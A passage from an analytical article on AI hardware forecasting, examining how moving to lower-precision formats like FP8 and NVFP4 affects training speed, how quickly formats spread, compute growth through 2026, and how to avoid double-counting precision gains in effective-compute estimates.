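| No further change | 1 | 20 |
| One move from 16 to 4 bits, measured training speed on a B200 | 1.59 | 32 |
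| One move from 16 to 4 bits, GB200 peak | 4 | 81 |
| One move from 16 to 4 bits, Rubin peak | 8.75 | 178 |
| Past 8-fold step continues as a yearly trend | 13.5 | 274 |

All rows assume that the 2.3-year trend continues and that the developer starts in 16 bits. Every figure except the measured speed is a peak rate, which doesn't account for any fall in utilisation. None of the figures includes the extra training that 4-bit arithmetic needs to reach the same loss. A developer who already trains in FP8 has less to gain, since moving to NVFP4 only doubles the peak rate on either chip.

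Rubin's result is closer to the mistaken extrapolation than to the GB200's result, so a forecaster who had assumed that speed exactly doubles each time the number of bits halves would have underestimated Rubin. But one larger increase doesn't show that the ratio between 4-bit and 16-bit speed will grow again in the generation after Rubin.

### How quickly new formats spread

The one-time gain from switching to a lower-precision format can look like a trend because developers switch at different times. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 of the 837 notable AI models it considered, all released since 2008. FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within about two years, reached half of new models after about three, and became the default within five.

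If an 8-fold gain in speed spreads evenly through an industry over four years, it raises the average speed by 68% a year and then adds no further growth. An analyst with data from only those four years would see what looked like steady exponential growth.

Epoch AI classified the models by searching their reports and published code for terms such as "fp16" and having a language model assess the relevant passages. This method made 8 mistakes on the 194 models that people had also checked by hand. Missing data are a bigger concern, since companies rarely publish the training details of their leading models. The first models to use a new format also tend to be among the largest of their year, so the data could miss them.

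Epoch AI expected that if FP8 followed the same pattern, it could become the standard format by about 2028, with 4-bit training possibly following later. By late 2026, some developers were ahead of that schedule. DeepSeek had trained its leading models in FP8 since 2024, and Nvidia had pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4. Others still trained in BF16, including the developers of the Beam language model, who used new B300 chips. These examples are consistent with large developers being well into a transition to FP8, but they don't establish whether more than half of new models use the format.

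The order of adoption may also differ from the forecast, in which FP8 becomes standard before 4-bit training spreads. Nvidia moved to 4 bits while many others were still using 16. Developers who skip FP8 would make both remaining halvings at once, from 16 bits to 4, and the industry's average speed would rise faster but for a shorter time.

Training runs labeled "FP8" also do some of their arithmetic in longer formats. Epoch AI classifies a mixed-precision run by its shorter format because most of the arithmetic uses that format. Even if the whole industry adopted FP8, it would therefore gain less than a factor of 2. At the speedup of 1.33 that Nvidia measured on the B200, adopting FP8 over four years would add only about 7% a year to the industry's growth.

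### Growth in late 2026

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about 6-fold. Growth showed some signs of slowing further since 2024, but these weren't statistically significant and might only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

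Earlier, in January 2026, Epoch AI estimated faster growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or a doubling every seven months, but that period includes the surge of 2023. Both estimates cover new sales. The total stock of computing power also includes older chips, so it grows at the same rate as sales only after sales have grown steadily for some time.

The estimate measures compute in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit operations. For Nvidia's main chips up to the B300, counting 16-bit operations instead would give nearly the same result, so little of the 2.5-fold annual growth comes from lower precision. Most comes from more chips and from chips that are faster in every format.

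Google's TPUs illustrate how growth in computing power divides between more chips and more powerful ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of its hardware findings, reports that the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The increase in chip numbers therefore accounts for a factor of 1.65, and the shift to more powerful chips for about 1.2.

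Nvidia's Rubin chip will raise estimates of compute growth more if they count 8-bit operations than if they count 16-bit ones. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin but had not recorded any sales of it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Suppose Nvidia's GB300s supply 60% of new computing power, and Nvidia replaces them with the same number of Rubin chips. A Rubin chip is 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 in 8-bit operations, so total new capacity would rise 2.5-fold. In 16-bit operations, it would rise only 1.36-fold. Estimates based on sales could thus rise by a normal year's growth because of one product change, and much of that gain would be useful only to customers who compute in 8 or 4 bits.

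A single company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the rest came from adding data centre capacity.

### How much precision gain is left

The gains from lower precision may be nearly exhausted. A 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit, and training in 4 bits already ends with a slightly higher loss. The large past gains also came more from the matrix unit than from narrower numbers, and current chips already have matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law on similar grounds, pointing out that systems with fewer bits can do less.

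The measured speedups are small too, because only about half the time in a BF16 training step on the B200 seems to go to the multiplications that change format. If the same share applied to Rubin, its peak ratio of 8.75 would make the whole step 1.8 times as fast, only slightly more than the 1.6 times from a ratio of 4. The larger ratio would add little unless the rest of the step also became faster.

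However, chip designers can still get more speed from short formats. Moving from 16 to 8 bits usually doubles speed, but on Nvidia's Rubin it does more than that, and Nvidia didn't slow down 16-bit arithmetic to get this result. A chip with hardly any 16-bit circuits could gain even more. In 2020 AI Impacts made a similar point about GPUs that divided their transistors between FP32 and FP16, and guessed that 16-bit operations could be much cheaper on a chip that did nothing else.

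Software can also improve, as Hu's faster 4-bit training and the better rounding methods show. When memory limits the speed of generating text, shorter weights help directly because a chip can read them faster. It can read NVFP4 weights, including their scale factors, up to 3.6 times as fast as 16-bit weights.

The second case is stronger for peak speeds and for generating text, while the first is stronger for training at equal quality. A developer who trains in BF16 today can reasonably expect shorter formats to give a gain of 1.5 to 2 times with current methods, before accounting for any extra training. Reaching the peak ratios of 4 or 9 would take further advances in both software and accuracy.

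For a forecast of total compute, the remaining gain matters less than the growth in chips. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-time fourfold gain brings any level of compute forward by 18 months, and a 1.59-fold gain brings it forward by 6 months. An error in the yearly growth rate matters more because it compounds.

### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters often multiply growth in physical computing power by algorithmic progress to get growth in "effective compute". Astral Codex Ten gives recent estimates of 3.6-fold annual growth in the physical compute used for the largest training runs and 3.0-fold annual growth from better algorithms, which multiply to about 10.7-fold. The multiplication is correct only if each improvement appears in exactly one of the two factors.

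Lower precision can be counted as both a hardware gain and algorithmic progress, because it needs circuits for short numbers and also methods such as loss scaling, master weights and stochastic rounding, which researchers would naturally call algorithms. Suppose a laboratory moves from FP32 to mixed precision on V100s. A hardware analyst notes that peak speed is 8 times as high in 16-bit as in FP32. A second analyst sees the same image model train in half the time on the same chips and records a twofold gain from better methods. Multiplying the two gives 16, but training is only twice as fast. In the growth product, the precision gain is 8, utilisation falls to a quarter of its former value, and there is no algorithmic progress.

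Whether a forecaster counts the gain from 16-bit arithmetic twice depends on how they measure algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who counted the training FLOP needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer. A FLOP count doesn't distinguish between bit widths, so changing the number format doesn't affect this measure. Measures based on training time or dollars do include the gain from 16-bit arithmetic, so a forecaster who combines them with 16-bit hardware speeds counts it twice.

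A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and leave the precision gain out entirely by combining an FP32 price trend for hardware with a FLOP count for algorithms. This would have missed most of the speed that training gained from 16-bit arithmetic after 2017.

Moving from BF16 to NVFP4 raises a B200's peak speed by a factor of 4 but its measured speed by a factor of only 1.59, so utilisation falls to 0.40 of its previous value. Matching the BF16 loss may take 1.45 times as many tokens. In a FLOP-based measure, this counts as algorithmic progress of 1 ÷ 1.45 = 0.69, a decline. Multiplying the three factors, 4 × 0.40 × 0.69, gives the net speedup of 1.1 estimated earlier. A forecaster who counted only the rise in peak speed would overestimate the training speedup by a factor of almost four.

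It is harder to decide whether a precision gain belongs to hardware or to algorithms than to avoid counting it twice. Epoch AI describes a cycle in which researchers try a shorter format on existing chips and gain a little speed and memory, then manufacturers build circuits for that format, which makes it worth using much more widely. Gupta and colleagues ran their 16-bit experiments before the tensor core existed, but Nvidia introduced its 4-bit training methods after it had put 4-bit circuits into its chips. An analyst can assign such a gain to either hardware or algorithms, as long as the other estimate leaves it out.
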